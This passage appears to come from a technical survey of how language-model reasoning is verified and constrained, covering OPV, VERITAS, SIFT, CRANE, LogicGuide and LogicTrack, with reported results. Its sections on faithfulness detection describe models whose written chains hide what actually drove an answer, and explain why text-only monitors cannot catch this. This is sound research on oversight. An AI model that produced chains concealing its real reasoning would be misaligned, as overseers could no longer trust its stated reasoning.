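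Human experts provide the labels. To make the best use of their time, the current version of OPV judges each solution several times, and the experts mainly annotate the solutions on which its verdicts differ. Wu and colleagues then retrain OPV, partly with reinforcement learning. The reward is −1 if OPV passes a flawed solution or faults a correct one. Otherwise it is positive, and it shrinks the further the predicted error is from the real one. Several rounds of annotation and retraining produced more than 40,000 expert annotations.

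The table shows results obtained without access to the reference answers, on about 2,200 held-out solutions. F1 combines precision and recall in one score out of 100.

| Verifier | F1, detecting whether there is an error | F1, locating the exact step |
|---|---|---|
| OPV (32 billion parameters) | 83.1 | 74.7 |
| The same model before this training | 75.5 | 71.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.7 | 68.7 |
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 76.3 | 67.3 |
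| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 70.4 | 66.0 |

Training added 7.6 points for detecting an error but only 3.6 for locating it. The last model in the table is a process reward model whose labels came from Monte Carlo estimation and a language-model judge. Wu and colleagues take its lower score as evidence that expert labels work better, but the model also differs from OPV in its design and base model. On ProcessBench, an older test with more obvious errors, OPV scored 93.8 for detection, slightly below gpt-oss-120b's 94.2.

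OPV also found that selecting training data by final answer can let through chains with flawed reasoning. It estimated that these made up 7.0% of a widely used dataset of chains with correct answers.

In practice, two of the theorems' assumptions did not hold. There was no infallible expert to learn from, since some cases were ambiguous even to experts, and Wu and colleagues left these out of reinforcement learning. Other models had also written the solutions in advance rather than in response to OPV's verdicts. The summary creates a further problem for checking faithfulness. If a chain mentions the professor and then moves on to melting points, a summary of the steps that support the answer may omit the mention of the professor, which was the only sign of his influence.

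### Detecting unfaithful chains from activations

Labels are harder to get for faithfulness than for correctness, because nobody can directly see what produced an answer. To get them, researchers either plant a cue or ask experts to annotate chains.

*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses BonaFide and FaithCoT-Bench, which label faithfulness in different ways. BonaFide contains 1,016 chains whose answers follow a misleading hint, and labels a chain faithful if it acknowledges relying on the hint. FaithCoT-Bench contains expert-labelled chains on algebra, logic, common misconceptions and biomedicine.

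Wang and colleagues' detector, VERITAS, feeds the question and the finished chain to an open model, either Qwen3-4B or Llama-3.1-8B, and records the activations at each layer. A technique called the Jacobian lens then estimates which words each activation makes the model more likely to write later. Wang and colleagues compared faithful and unfaithful chains for the same question and found words that go with faithful chains, such as "text", "provided" and "assess". For a new chain, VERITAS measures how strongly the activations point towards these words, at which layers and stages of the chain, and how this changes along the way. A simple classifier uses these measurements to classify the chain as faithful or unfaithful.

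The VERITAS results are in balanced accuracy, the average of the detector's accuracy on faithful chains and on unfaithful ones, so guessing scores 50%. Across five datasets, VERITAS averaged 74.9% with Qwen3-4B and 73.7% with Llama-3.1-8B, against 65.5% and 64.4% for the strongest rival methods. It did best on BonaFide, at 85% and 88%, and worst on biomedical questions, at 64% and 62%. Language-model judges that read only the text averaged 57.5% and 50.2%. Those judges were 2024 models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, so their scores are weak evidence of how well a current frontier model would do.

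When Wang and colleagues moved the classifier from one FaithCoT-Bench dataset to another without retraining, it kept 88% to 90% of its balanced accuracy. But guessing alone gives 50% balanced accuracy, so the loss is larger when measured against guessing. With Qwen3-4B, the average fell from about 72% to about 64%, which is roughly a third of the classifier's advantage over guessing. A classifier trained on Llama's activations kept 81% to 89% of its balanced accuracy when applied to Qwen's, leaving it at only about 56% to 60%.

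*SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector designed to be more robust to such changes. It also uses a model's activations, measuring how much they change from layer to layer and step to step, whether the final answer is already readable in the first half of the chain, and how stable the model's attention is. The training and test data are 14,996 chains from 750 questions, each in ten versions, such as a paraphrase, a translation or a version with an added cue. Some labels follow from how the researchers built the version, for instance by adding a cue that settles the answer, and human auditors checked the labels. Training penalizes SIFT for relying on patterns that hold in only some versions.

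The figures below are AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random faithful chain above a random unfaithful one. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Familiar chains | New subject | New model | New language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIFT | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Responses to edited chains | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Classifier on final-layer activations | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
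| Attention stability | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.48 |

The detector that scored highest on familiar chains also had the largest drop in score on new ones, so a high score in a paper may be a poor guide to performance on a different model or task. SIFT's score dropped least, but in a separate test it scored only 0.54 to 0.66 when moved from one open-weight model to another.

A detector's verdict should also stay the same when only the wording of a chain changes. SIFT's verdict changed in about 10% of such cases, and the other detectors' verdicts changed in 25% to 31%. Mohammad and colleagues attribute over 80% of this instability to randomness in training the detectors, but their breakdown shows a share that high only for the attention-based detector. For the other five, including SIFT, the share is about 30% or less.

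SIFT gives no verdict on about half of the chains, which partly explains its results. On the rest, it has a statistical guarantee that at most a quarter of its verdicts are wrong. The guarantee holds only for large samples, and only if new chains come from the same distribution as those used for calibration, so it doesn't hold under the shifts that SIFT was meant to withstand. SIFT also abstains more often on long chains, on chains from a new language or model, and on chains with wrong answers, so the chains it does judge are easier. When Mohammad and colleagues made SIFT and an ensemble of an older detector each judge 70% of chains, they found no significant difference between the two.

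### The same text from two models

Suppose two models receive the metals question with the professor's opinion attached. An informed model compares the melting points and would answer B even without the professor's opinion. A deferential model takes B from the professor, fills in the melting points afterwards, and would otherwise answer D. Both write the gallium chain word for word, but the chain is faithful only for the informed model.

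A text-only check is a function f(x, c, a) of the prompt, the chain and the answer. If two models produce the same chain and answer for the same prompt, but only one model's chain is faithful, f returns the same verdict for both and is wrong about one of them. A larger checker or more training data would not help, because the input lacks the information that distinguishes the models.

Text-only checks can still be useful. Some chains are visibly unfaithful, like the one that gives a hypotenuse of 16 and then adds 13. Unfaithful chains may also tend to read differently from faithful ones, and a detector can learn the difference. But if 30% of the chains with the same text are unfaithful, the best possible text-only check labels them all faithful and is wrong 30% of the time.

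This limit applies to process reward models, language-model judges and VeriCoT. It also applies to much of VERITAS's evidence, even though VERITAS uses activations, because those activations come from a model that reads the finished chain, which a different model usually wrote. Qwen3-4B would produce identical activations for the two identical gallium chains. Only activations from the model that wrote the chains could distinguish them.

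### What reruns, resampling and activations add

A counterfactual rerun without the professor's sentence distinguishes the two models, because the informed model still answers B and the deferential one answers D. But as with planted cues, each rerun tests only an influence that someone has thought of. Sampling is also random, so each test needs several runs. Editing every step of a 20-step chain and sampling ten continuations each time takes 200 continuations, or about as much text as 100 complete chains. Training methods that reward a chain for helping a simulator predict the answers to changed prompts also need reruns.

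Reruns also have a limit. Mohammad and colleagues prove that if a faithful and an unfaithful model respond identically to every intervention in a given set, no detector that uses only those responses can tell them apart, because it receives the same input from both. A wider set of interventions may separate the models. But if their policies are the same for every prompt and every partial chain, no rerun can separate them, and any difference lies in their internal computation.

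Resampling means running the same prompt again. It doesn't require guessing the influence or having access to the model's internals, but each sample requires generating a full chain. It may produce a chain that mentions the professor when the original did not, as it did in Zaman and Srivastava's experiments. But if every sample compares melting points and none mentions him, resampling can't distinguish the informed model from the deferential one, because nothing in the prompt has changed.

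Reading activations takes little compute once a detector exists. SIFT needs one pass through the model per chain, which takes two to five seconds on a single data-centre GPU. But it finds only a correlation with the training labels, and the transfer results suggest that each new model needs fresh labels. Activation patching gives direct causal evidence but requires more preparation. The method that Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane used needs a known alternative result for every step, which is seldom available in ordinary mathematics. They also had to choose the right layer. In Qwen3-4B the effect of patching a step had vanished by layer 20 of 36, probably because earlier layers had already extracted the needed information from the step. Testing only later layers would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion that the steps did not matter.

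Patching can also reveal a weakness that text editing partly hides. In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, patching showed that the share of steps carrying the answer fell from 68% in chains of two lookups to 30% in chains of six. Text editing gave figures 9 to 19 points higher throughout. Both reading and patching require access to the model's internals, so users of a closed model depend on its developer for either.

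### When unfaithful chains are rare

How much a user can trust a detector's warning also depends on how common unfaithful chains are. Suppose that 5% of 1,000 chains are unfaithful, and that a detector catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the faithful ones. It would flag 135 chains, of which only 40, or about 30%, would be unfaithful.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful | 40 | 10 | 50 |
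| Faithful | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flagged chains, or 30%, are unfaithful, even though the detector's balanced accuracy is 85%, about what VERITAS achieved on BonaFide with Qwen3-4B. On BonaFide, where 87.5% of the chains are unfaithful, about 98% of the chains flagged by the same detector would be unfaithful. A detector closer to VERITAS's average, which catches 75% of unfaithful chains and wrongly flags 25% of faithful ones, would flag 275 of the 1,000 chains, and about one in seven of those would be unfaithful.

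The detector in the table still saves work. A reviewer who examines only the 135 flagged chains, instead of all 1,000, can find 40 of the 50 unfaithful ones. Of the chains that pass, 1.2% are unfaithful, compared with 5% of all chains. The reviewer could also run compute-intensive tests on only the flagged chains. At 200 continuations per chain, this would take 27,000 continuations instead of 200,000, and it should clear many of the 95 false alarms. The ten unfaithful chains that passed would not get a second test. Testing a random sample of the passed chains would give some idea of how many are unfaithful, but a sample of 100 would contain only about one unfaithful chain.

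## Grammar-constrained decoding and CRANE

Constrained decoding blocks illegal tokens while the model is writing, whereas solvers, learned verifiers and detectors judge a finished chain. Developers mostly use it because a program that reads the model's output, such as a database or a theorem prover, can fail if one bracket is missing. They usually write the rules as a formal grammar, which defines exactly which strings are legal. They can apply the grammar to everything the model writes or only to the answer after the chain of thought. That choice affects how well the model reasons and how closely its answer follows the chain.

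### Token masking

Suppose a program needs the answer to the metals question in JSON, a text format with named fields. The only legal outputs are `{"answer": "B"}` and the same text with A, C or D in place of B. The decoder tracks the output's place in the grammar. Once the model has written `{"answer": "`, the next token must be one of the four letters. If the model gives B a probability of 0.5, D 0.3 and the word "gallium" 0.2, the decoder sets the probability of "gallium" to zero and divides the other two by their sum, 0.8, which raises B to 0.625 and D to 0.375. The decoder then samples one of them, updates its place in the grammar and moves on to the next token.

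In symbols, let y be the text so far and Z(y) the total probability that the model gives to legal next tokens. The masked probability of a token v is

q(v | y) = p(v | y) / Z(y) if v is legal after y, and 0 otherwise.

A token is legal if the output so far, with that token added, can still be completed into one the grammar accepts. The decoder lets the model stop only where the grammar allows an output to end, so every finished output is well formed. However, the mask doesn't ensure that generation finishes. Inside a text field, for example, almost any character is legal, so a model can repeat itself endlessly. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) reports this happening, more often with smaller models.

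Štulc and Drchal (2026), in *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling*, measured how often the guarantee fails in practice. Their decoder makes a model copy a text while marking passages in it, such as names or grammatical errors. At each step it allows only tokens that continue the text word for word or form a valid tag. About 56 of 255,312 generations (0.022%) by six open-weight models failed to reproduce the text. In every failure, a reasoning model had used up its token budget or never closed its reasoning.

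With this constraint, the model can only mark passages that occur in the source, which is a small part of groundedness. A rival method, in which the model quoted each passage with some context, lost 8.5% of its passages because it could not locate them. But the model can still mark the wrong passage, which was the remaining source of error on four of the six datasets.

### Masking is not conditioning

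Masking guarantees a legal output, but it can change which legal output the model tends to produce. Suppose the grammar accepts only AX and BX. The model starts with A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time. It continues with X 1% of the time after A and 90% of the time after B.

| | AX | BX | Illegal output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.9% | 9% | 90.1% |
| Token masking | 90% | 10% | 0% |
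| Conditioning on a legal output | 9.1% | 90.9% | 0% |

Conditioning keeps the model's own probabilities but counts only the legal outputs. Without a constraint, BX is ten times as likely as AX, so conditioning gives A a probability of about 9%. Masking leaves A at 90%, because both A and B can begin a legal output and the mask blocks neither. After A, the mask forces the model to write X, which it would almost never have chosen there.

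*AdapTrack* (2025) gives a general formula for the effect. For two legal outputs s and s′, masking multiplies the ratio of the probability of s to that of s′ by the product of the Z values along s′, divided by the product along s. Here the product is 0.01 along AX and 0.9 along BX, so the ratio of AX to BX grows by a factor of 90, from 0.1 to 9.

To sample from the conditional distribution, the decoder would have to look ahead. Let h(y) be the probability that the model, continuing freely from y, ends with a legal output. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves that the correct probability of the next token is

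p(v | y, legal) = p(v | y) · h(yv) / h(y).

In the example, h is 0.01 after A, 0.9 after B and 0.099 at the start, so A gets a probability of 0.9 × 0.01 / 0.099, or 9.1%. Computing h is hard because it requires adding up the probabilities of all legal endings. Sampling freely and discarding illegal outputs also gives the exact conditional distribution, but even in this small example it would take about ten attempts per legal output.

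### Grammar-aligned decoding and its successors

Park and colleagues (2024) proposed the first correction in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*. They define the task as producing outputs that always fit the grammar and occur with their correct conditional probabilities. Because an exact solution is intractable in general, their algorithm, ASAp, estimates h from earlier samples. It begins as ordinary masking, with h set to 1 everywhere. Each sample shows how much probability the model gave to illegal continuations, and ASAp lowers its estimates accordingly. In the example, one sample that starts with A lowers the estimate of h after A to 0.01. The next sample has about an 8% chance of starting with A, close to the correct 9%.

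Real grammars have far more than two openings, and ASAp must discover the illegal continuations of each. According to *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024), the number of errors to discover can grow exponentially with the length of the output. In the tests in *The Parser Already Knows* (2026), ASAp took about 84 minutes to produce one sample from a full grammar for SQL, the database query language. That paper's method trains a small correction model once, in advance, and then produces a sample from the same grammar in three to four seconds. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) instead uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that approach a target distribution through a sequence of random moves.

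*GrammarRL* (2026) trains the model by reinforcement learning with the mask applied and rewards complete outputs, so the model can learn to avoid openings whose legal endings earn little reward. It aims to improve outputs rather than recover the original model's distribution, although a penalty keeps the trained model close to that distribution.

Exact conditioning is possible in some diffusion language models, which predict many positions of a text at once and refine them over several steps. At each step, the predictions for different positions are independent. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) uses this independence to sample exactly from the legal combinations, for rules that a finite-state machine can check. The proof covers the predictions at a single step.

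### Why an answer-only grammar limits reasoning

Even correcting the distortion perfectly would not help a model that cannot write out its reasoning before it answers. *CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) analyses problems with a finite set of possible answers, such as whether a network of one-way links contains a path from one given point to another. If the grammar accepts only "yes" or "no", the model has to answer with its first token, after a single pass through its layers.

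Earlier theoretical work showed that a model with a fixed number of layers, and numerical precision that grows with the logarithm of the input length, can compute no more in one pass than a constant-depth threshold circuit can. These circuits are made of simple gates, and their depth stays the same however long the input is. The class of problems they can solve is called TC⁰. The path problem is among the hardest in another class, NL, and most theorists believe that the two classes differ. If they do, no such model can solve the path problem for networks of every size under a yes-or-no grammar.

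A chain of thought removes this limit because the model can write down intermediate results and read them back. For any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, there is a fixed-depth language model that can simulate t steps of the machine by writing t tokens. Banerjee and colleagues therefore extend the output grammar G to

Gₐ → R G,

where R generates the reasoning and G the answer. In their proof, R accepts only strings that encode the machine's successive states. The model can carry out the whole computation under this grammar, and the part after R is always a legal answer.

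The proof shows that a suitable model exists, but not that any particular trained model will make good use of the extra room to reason. The negative result covers only finite sets of answers, and Banerjee and colleagues leave infinite ones open. That result also doesn't depend on the mask. A model that followed an instruction to reply with one word would face the same limit, because it too would have no chain of thought.

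### How CRANE switches the constraint on and off

Nobody can write a grammar that covers all useful reasoning in ordinary prose, so the CRANE algorithm leaves that reasoning unconstrained. The prompt tells the model to put mathematical expressions between the delimiters `<<` and `>>` and gives examples. CRANE turns the grammar on when `<<` appears and off after `>>`. This can happen several times in one response, since the model can also use the delimiters for intermediate calculations.

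In one test problem, the model must write a formula, in the problem's variables, for the price of hiring a vehicle. Some hours are free, the first paid hour has a set price, and each later hour costs a multiple of that price. Under an answer-only grammar, the model wrote a syntactically valid formula that applied the first-hour price to every hour, including the free ones, and then added the charge for later hours. For a five-hour hire with two free hours, a first-hour price of $10 and a multiplier of 2, that formula gives $90 instead of $50. With an unconstrained chain of thought and no grammar, the model's formula contained a syntax error. With CRANE, the model reasoned first and then wrote a correct formula.

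Banerjee and colleagues tested nine models on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems with variables in place of numbers. These are the results for five of them:

| Model | Accuracy: answer-only grammar | Accuracy: free chain, no grammar | Accuracy: CRANE | Valid syntax: free chain | Valid syntax: CRANE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 22% | 26% | 31% | 90% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29% | 29% | 38% | 82% | 94% |
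| Llama-3.1-8B | 26% | 30% | 33% | 95% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 13% | 21% | 31% | 87% | 92% |
| QwQ-32B | 38% | 43% | 46% | 87% | 88% |

On all nine models, CRANE beat the free chain by 2 to 10 percentage points and the answer-only grammar by 3 to 18. Fewer syntax errors explain part of the gain over the free chain, but not for Llama-3.1-8B, whose syntax was equally good with both methods. CRANE also limited expressions to variables that appear in the problem, which may have helped.

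Up to 12% of CRANE's answers still had invalid syntax. The grammar applies only after the model writes `<<`, and only the prompt encourages the model to write it. CRANE therefore gives up some of the guarantee of valid syntax in return for better reasoning.

The FOLIO task was to translate 203 reasoning problems into logic for the prover Prover9. CRANE's accuracy on three models was 31% to 46%, which was 3 to 7 points higher than with a grammar applied throughout. That grammar let the models reason in comments, and all three did at least as well with it as with an unconstrained chain of thought. These results fit the theory that a grammar covering the whole output does less harm if it lets the model reason.

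### Reasoning first, constraining afterwards

CRANE can still restrict part of the chain. If the grammar has no rounding function, a model that needs to round an intermediate result may use a function that drops the decimals instead. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *Thinking Before Constraining* and propose a decoder called In-Writing. It lets the model reason freely until the model tries to end its output, then makes it add the answer in JSON.

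Accuracy depends heavily on when the decoder switches to constrained decoding. One version also switched at the first opening brace, which can appear in the middle of a calculation. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen3.5-9B scored 61.9% with that version and 93.4% when the decoder switched only at the end of the reasoning. The same model scored 85.7% when it had to write its reasoning inside a JSON field.

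Nguyen and colleagues also report scores up to 32 points above CRANE's on GSM-Symbolic. But they took CRANE's scores from the original paper and graded their own outputs by hand, accepting different rounding and division operators as equivalent. The comparison therefore doesn't establish which method is better.

Much of the apparent harm from constraints may come from the prompt. In *Constrained Decoding* (2026), Nguyen, Silva and colleagues compare constrained and unconstrained runs with the same prompt and required format. They distinguish between format constraints, which enforce only the structure, validity constraints, which also exclude impossible answers, and reasoning constraints, which restrict the chain of thought.

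For the first two kinds, they prove that masking never lowers the probability of the correct answer if that answer is legal and the prompt, format and chain stay the same. This is because masking divides the answer's probability by the product of the Z values at its tokens, and each Z is at most 1.

This is consistent with the distortion in the earlier example. If BX is the correct answer, masking raises its probability from 9% to 10%, as the theorem requires. But masking also raises the probability of the wrong answer, AX, from 0.9% to 90%. Most of the outputs that the program could not read have become readable wrong answers, which may be worse for a user who would have noticed a failure.

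The experiments used eleven open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The largest was used only to extract answers from other models' chains. One task was to join the last letters of four names, and its validity constraint required the answer to have exactly four letters. Llama3-8B scored 53.6% on this task when it reasoned freely and wrote its answer in JSON without a mask. A format constraint did not change that score, but the validity constraint raised it by 17.4 points to 71.0%, the largest gain from any validity constraint.

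When the same model had to reason inside JSON, it scored 0% without a mask and 2.0% with the full constraint, so the requested format caused the failure. With the full constraint, Qwen3.5-27B scored 93.3% when reasoning inside JSON and 95.7% when reasoning freely, a much smaller gap.

The theorem doesn't extend to reasoning constraints, because they can remove good chains of thought as well as bad ones. Forcing models to start with "Let's think step by step" generally helped, but it lowered Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on competition mathematics by 6.6%.

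### Valid names, wrong choices

Software agents often act by calling functions, which are named operations such as looking up a weather forecast. A constraint can stop a model from inventing a function, but it can't ensure that the model picks the right one. *Brief Is Better* (Qi, 2026) tested such a constraint on 200 tasks that each offered two to four functions. The constraint computed the probability of each complete function name and selected the most probable one. Comparing whole names avoids the distortion of judging an output by its first token, and it is practical here because there are so few candidates. The model then wrote the function's arguments, such as a city and a date, without a constraint.

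| Setting | Wrong valid function: 1.5B model | Wrong valid function: 7B model | Accuracy: 1.5B model | Accuracy: 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, free | 30.5% | 16.0% | 44.0% | 40.5% |
| No reasoning, constrained | 24.5% | 9.5% | 47.5% | 58.5% |
| 32 tokens of reasoning, free | 1.5% | under 1% | 64.0% | 82.5% |
| 32 tokens of reasoning, constrained | 1.5% | 0.0% | 62.5% | 63.5% |

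The constraint eliminated invented function names, but without reasoning the two models still chose a wrong function from the list in 24.5% and 9.5% of tasks. A short chain of thought nearly eliminated these errors, with or without the constraint. Longer chains made these small models less accurate. With 256 tokens of reasoning and no constraint, the smaller model invented a function in 18% of tasks and got 25.0% right. With the constraint, it got 58.0% right.

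With 32 tokens of reasoning, however, the constraint lowered the larger model's accuracy by 19 points, and every remaining failure was in the arguments. Qi attributes this to the decoder inserting the function name as fixed text, which disturbed what the model wrote next. Both models come from the Qwen2.5 family and had no special training for long reasoning, so current agents may behave differently.

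Qi's preferred method prompts the model to name the function first and then list the key arguments. It scored 83.0% on the larger model and produced no invented names in its final calls. But because the model chooses the function before it writes anything else, the rest of the chain cannot have caused that choice.

### What a free chain implies for faithfulness

If the constraint covers only the answer, the policy's first factor, π(c | x), stays the same for a given prompt, and only the second, π(a | x, c), changes. The model is as likely to write any given chain as it would be without the constraint, so it is just as likely to mention the professor. In the metals example, the grammar accepts the gallium chain followed by B, but it would also accept the same chain followed by D, because it checks only that the answer is one of four letters.

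The mask can strengthen or weaken the link between chain and answer. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' last-letter problems, the chain correctly listed a, a, d and y, but the model answered "aaday". When constrained to four letters, it answered "aady", which matches the chain. The constraint ruled out a fifth letter but would also have allowed "aada", so the match still depended on the model's choice of letters.

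In-Writing also produced mismatches in the other direction. One chain concluded that a pension was worth $52,500, but the answer field contained 52, perhaps because the number format did not allow a comma. Another chain ended with "The final answer is 0", but the answer field contained 30. All four numbers were wrong, so the mask did not lower accuracy, but a reader of either chain would have expected a different answer.

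In such cases, the mask influences the answer, but the chain cannot show this because the model finishes it before the mask takes effect. Developers can detect when this might have happened by multiplying the Z values along the answer. If the product is close to 1, the mask removed almost nothing, and the model would very probably have given the same answer without it. If the product is low, the model was likely to write something else, so the answer is worth comparing with the chain.

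Extending the grammar to the chain of thought would not make the chain more faithful, and could make it less so. If the grammar accepts only arithmetic, the model cannot write that it followed the professor's opinion, so every chain would omit his influence. An unconstrained chain may omit it too, but if the model does mention it, a monitor can see it. Constraints on the logical content of steps can rule out invalid inferences, which a grammar of symbols cannot do, but the model may still reach its answer without using the valid inferences it wrote.

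## LogicGuide: allowing only steps that follow

*Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (Poesia, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) uses token masking to constrain the logical content of a step as well as its form. Its system, LogicGuide, lets a model write a formal inference only if a proof system can derive it from assumptions the model has already translated into logic.

### How the guide works

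The model writes ordinary text until it opens double square brackets. Inside them, it can declare an object, a property or a relation, state an axiom, set a goal, or make an inference. For everything except inferences, LogicGuide enforces only the syntax, because it cannot guarantee that the model has understood an English sentence correctly.

For inferences, LogicGuide uses Peano, a theorem-proving environment that lists every statement derivable in a single step. If A is the set of axioms and s₁ to sₖ are the inferences so far, the next one must satisfy

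sₖ₊₁ ∈ {φ : φ follows in one step from A and s₁, …, sₖ}.

The decoder masks everything else. If no new statement follows, the model can output only the word "nothing". After closing the brackets, the model restates the inference in English without any constraint.

In one test problem, GPT-3 received 17 rules and the fact that Alex is a sheep, and had to decide whether "Alex is not bitter" is true. Two of the rules apply to sheep: sheep are bitter, and every sheep is a vertebrate.

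| Inference | New statements that follow in one step | GPT-3's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alex is bitter; Alex is a vertebrate | Alex is a vertebrate |
| 2 | Alex is bitter; Alex is a mammal; Alex is dull | Alex is dull |
| 3 | Alex is bitter; Alex is a mammal | Alex is a mammal |
| 4 to 13 | Alex is bitter, and others | Ten more facts, such as that Alex is a cow |
| 14 | Alex is bitter | Alex is bitter |

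GPT-3 then correctly answered "False". The proof needed only the last of the 14 steps, which GPT-3 wrote only when no other new statement was left. Poesia and colleagues attribute the detour to the model's strong bias towards wrong conclusions, which the guide blocked. Every step is valid, but a reader can't tell from the chain that the mask forced the last one.

The unconstrained English can also differ from the formal steps. In another problem, GPT-3.5 Turbo had to decide whether a cow needs a cat. It formally derived that the *squirrel* does not need the cat, then wrote that the cow does not need the cat and that the goal was proved. The answer was right, but the chain was two legal inferences short of proving it. Developers can detect such cases by checking in Peano whether the model has reached the goal.

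### Results on 2023 models

Poesia and colleagues tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 Turbo and LLaMA 13B on PrOntoQA and ProofWriter, two sets of artificial deduction problems. PrOntoQA has three versions, with rules that agree with common sense, contradict it or use invented words. With LogicGuide, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo were nearly perfect on PrOntoQA and improved from about chance to about 80% on ProofWriter. LLaMA gained 10 to 20 points on the PrOntoQA versions that contradict common sense or use invented words. It lost accuracy on the common-sense version, where it could answer without reasoning, and on ProofWriter, where its formalizations were often inconsistent.

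LogicGuide raised GPT-3's accuracy from 61.6% to 80.0% and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 66.7% to 78.3% on 60 new problems about which calendar actions an assistant may or must take.

Formalization errors usually left a model unable to prove anything, and guided models formally derived a wrong answer in only 1.6% of solutions. When these models ran out of inferences, they declined to answer in 78% of cases, although the prompt had not shown them how to do so. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only unguided model that ever declined to answer, and it did so in 9% of its predictions.

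Current models can solve such simple problems without LogicGuide. *LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5-nano, the smallest model in its family, scored 100% on its PrOntoQA and ProofWriter test sets with an ordinary chain of thought. LogicGuide could still certify the steps on those test sets, but it could not improve accuracy.

### Beliefs that interfere with deduction

Suppose some librarians are happy people and some happy people are healthy people. It doesn't follow that some librarians are healthy, because the happy librarians and the healthy happy people may be different people. People and language models often accept this argument anyway because the conclusion is plausible. Psychologists call this a content effect.

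When conclusions agreed with common sense, all three unguided models tended to call the argument valid whether it was or not. They scored close to chance, with GPT-3.5 Turbo slightly better at 60%. With LogicGuide, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo came close to perfect accuracy whether the conclusions were plausible, implausible or about made-up things. LLaMA reached 60% to 77%, held back by errors such as translating "some X are Y" as "X implies Y".

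The guide reduced content effects without removing them, since it could ensure that an inference was valid but not that the model would use it. In one problem, GPT-3.5 Turbo correctly derived that Sam, a snake, is a sheep. It then wrote in its unconstrained text that this contradicted Sam's being a snake, and stopped without solving the problem.

### Training on certified chains

Poesia and colleagues also used LogicGuide to improve the Self-Taught Reasoner, a method in which a model solves problems, trains on its own chains that end in correct answers, and repeats. The method works poorly on true-or-false questions because a guess is right half the time, so chains with bad reasoning get into the training data.

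LLaMA went through two rounds of training on PrOntoQA, with 200 problems in each. Training on all unguided chains with correct answers brought no meaningful improvement. Training on guided chains with correct answers raised accuracy from 72% to 80% after one round, but some of those chains still ended in a guess. Training only on chains whose answers Peano had certified raised accuracy to as much as 86%.

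Poesia and colleagues also tested whether the benefit carries over to problems that are hard to formalize. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 120 of its own correct solutions to PrOntoQA and ProofWriter problems, then tested it without LogicGuide on ReClor, a set of reading and logic questions from standardized exams. It scored 65% after fine-tuning on solutions generated with LogicGuide, 58.3% after fine-tuning on solutions generated without it, and 52.5% with no fine-tuning.

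Some of this gain may come from a change in style. In one ReClor question about a patient's argument, the original model analyzed every option at length and rejected them all, while both fine-tuned versions gave a one-sentence analysis and chose the right option. The difference of almost seven points between the two fine-tuned versions is stronger evidence that guided chains are better training examples. But on ReClor the model writes ordinary text, so none of its steps is guaranteed to follow.

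### Checking each step before the next

LogicTrack lets the model write any step it likes, then checks it before the model continues. Each step lists its premises, any background assumption, such as that a father is a parent, and a conclusion. GPT-4o-mini translates these into logic, and the Z3 solver tests whether the conclusion follows. The step then receives a score:

score = λ · fidelity + (1 − λ) · verification

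Fidelity is 1 if the premises come from the problem, the background assumptions are acceptable, and the premises and assumptions can all be true together. Otherwise it is 0. Verification is 1 if the conclusion follows, 0 if the solver refutes it or cannot read the translation, and between 0 and 1 if the solver can't decide. The weight λ sets how much fidelity and verification each count.

LogicTrack accepts a step if it scores at least 0.8 and the chain's average stays at or above 0.5. Otherwise, the model receives the error report and rewrites the step. Hu and colleagues' main experiments allowed at most two attempts per step. If every attempt fails, LogicTrack keeps the highest-scoring one, so a finished chain may contain steps that the solver rejected.

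The table shows averages over eight reasoning benchmarks for four of the seven models.

| Model | Correct answer: ordinary chain | Correct answer: LogicTrack | Correct answer and all steps verified: ordinary chain | Correct answer and all steps verified: LogicTrack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.7% | 78.5% | 21.5% | 46.6% |
| GPT-5-nano | 68.5% | 70.4% | 26.1% | 39.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81.0% | 81.1% | 19.4% | 27.3% |
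| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.1% | 56.8% | 9.2% | 32.8% |

Far more chains passed every check, partly because LogicTrack selects steps with the same kind of check that measures its success. Accuracy rose by less than two points for every model except GPT-4o-mini. Results also varied by task. On LogiQA, a reading-comprehension benchmark, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61.9% to 54.6%.

On the tax-law cases in SARA, Hu and colleagues tested each part of the score separately. Fidelity alone, which doesn't test whether conclusions follow, raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 60.3% to 71.0%. Verification alone raised it to 73.2%, and combining the two raised it no further. But the share of unverified steps rose from 32.6% to 37.2% with fidelity alone and fell to 10.8% with the combination. Verification therefore mattered more for the validity of the steps than for the answers.

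Hu and colleagues also fine-tuned three open models on about 6,000 examples, many of which show a rejected step, a special token that signals a retry, and a corrected continuation. Llama's average accuracy rose to 68.1%, compared with 56.8% with LogicTrack. But seven of the eight benchmarks also supplied training data. On SARA, the exception, training raised Llama's accuracy by 10.3 points and Qwen2.5-7B's by 1.1, but lowered Mistral-7B's by 8.1. The trained models run without a solver, so nothing verifies the steps they write.

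### Tracking the remaining possibilities

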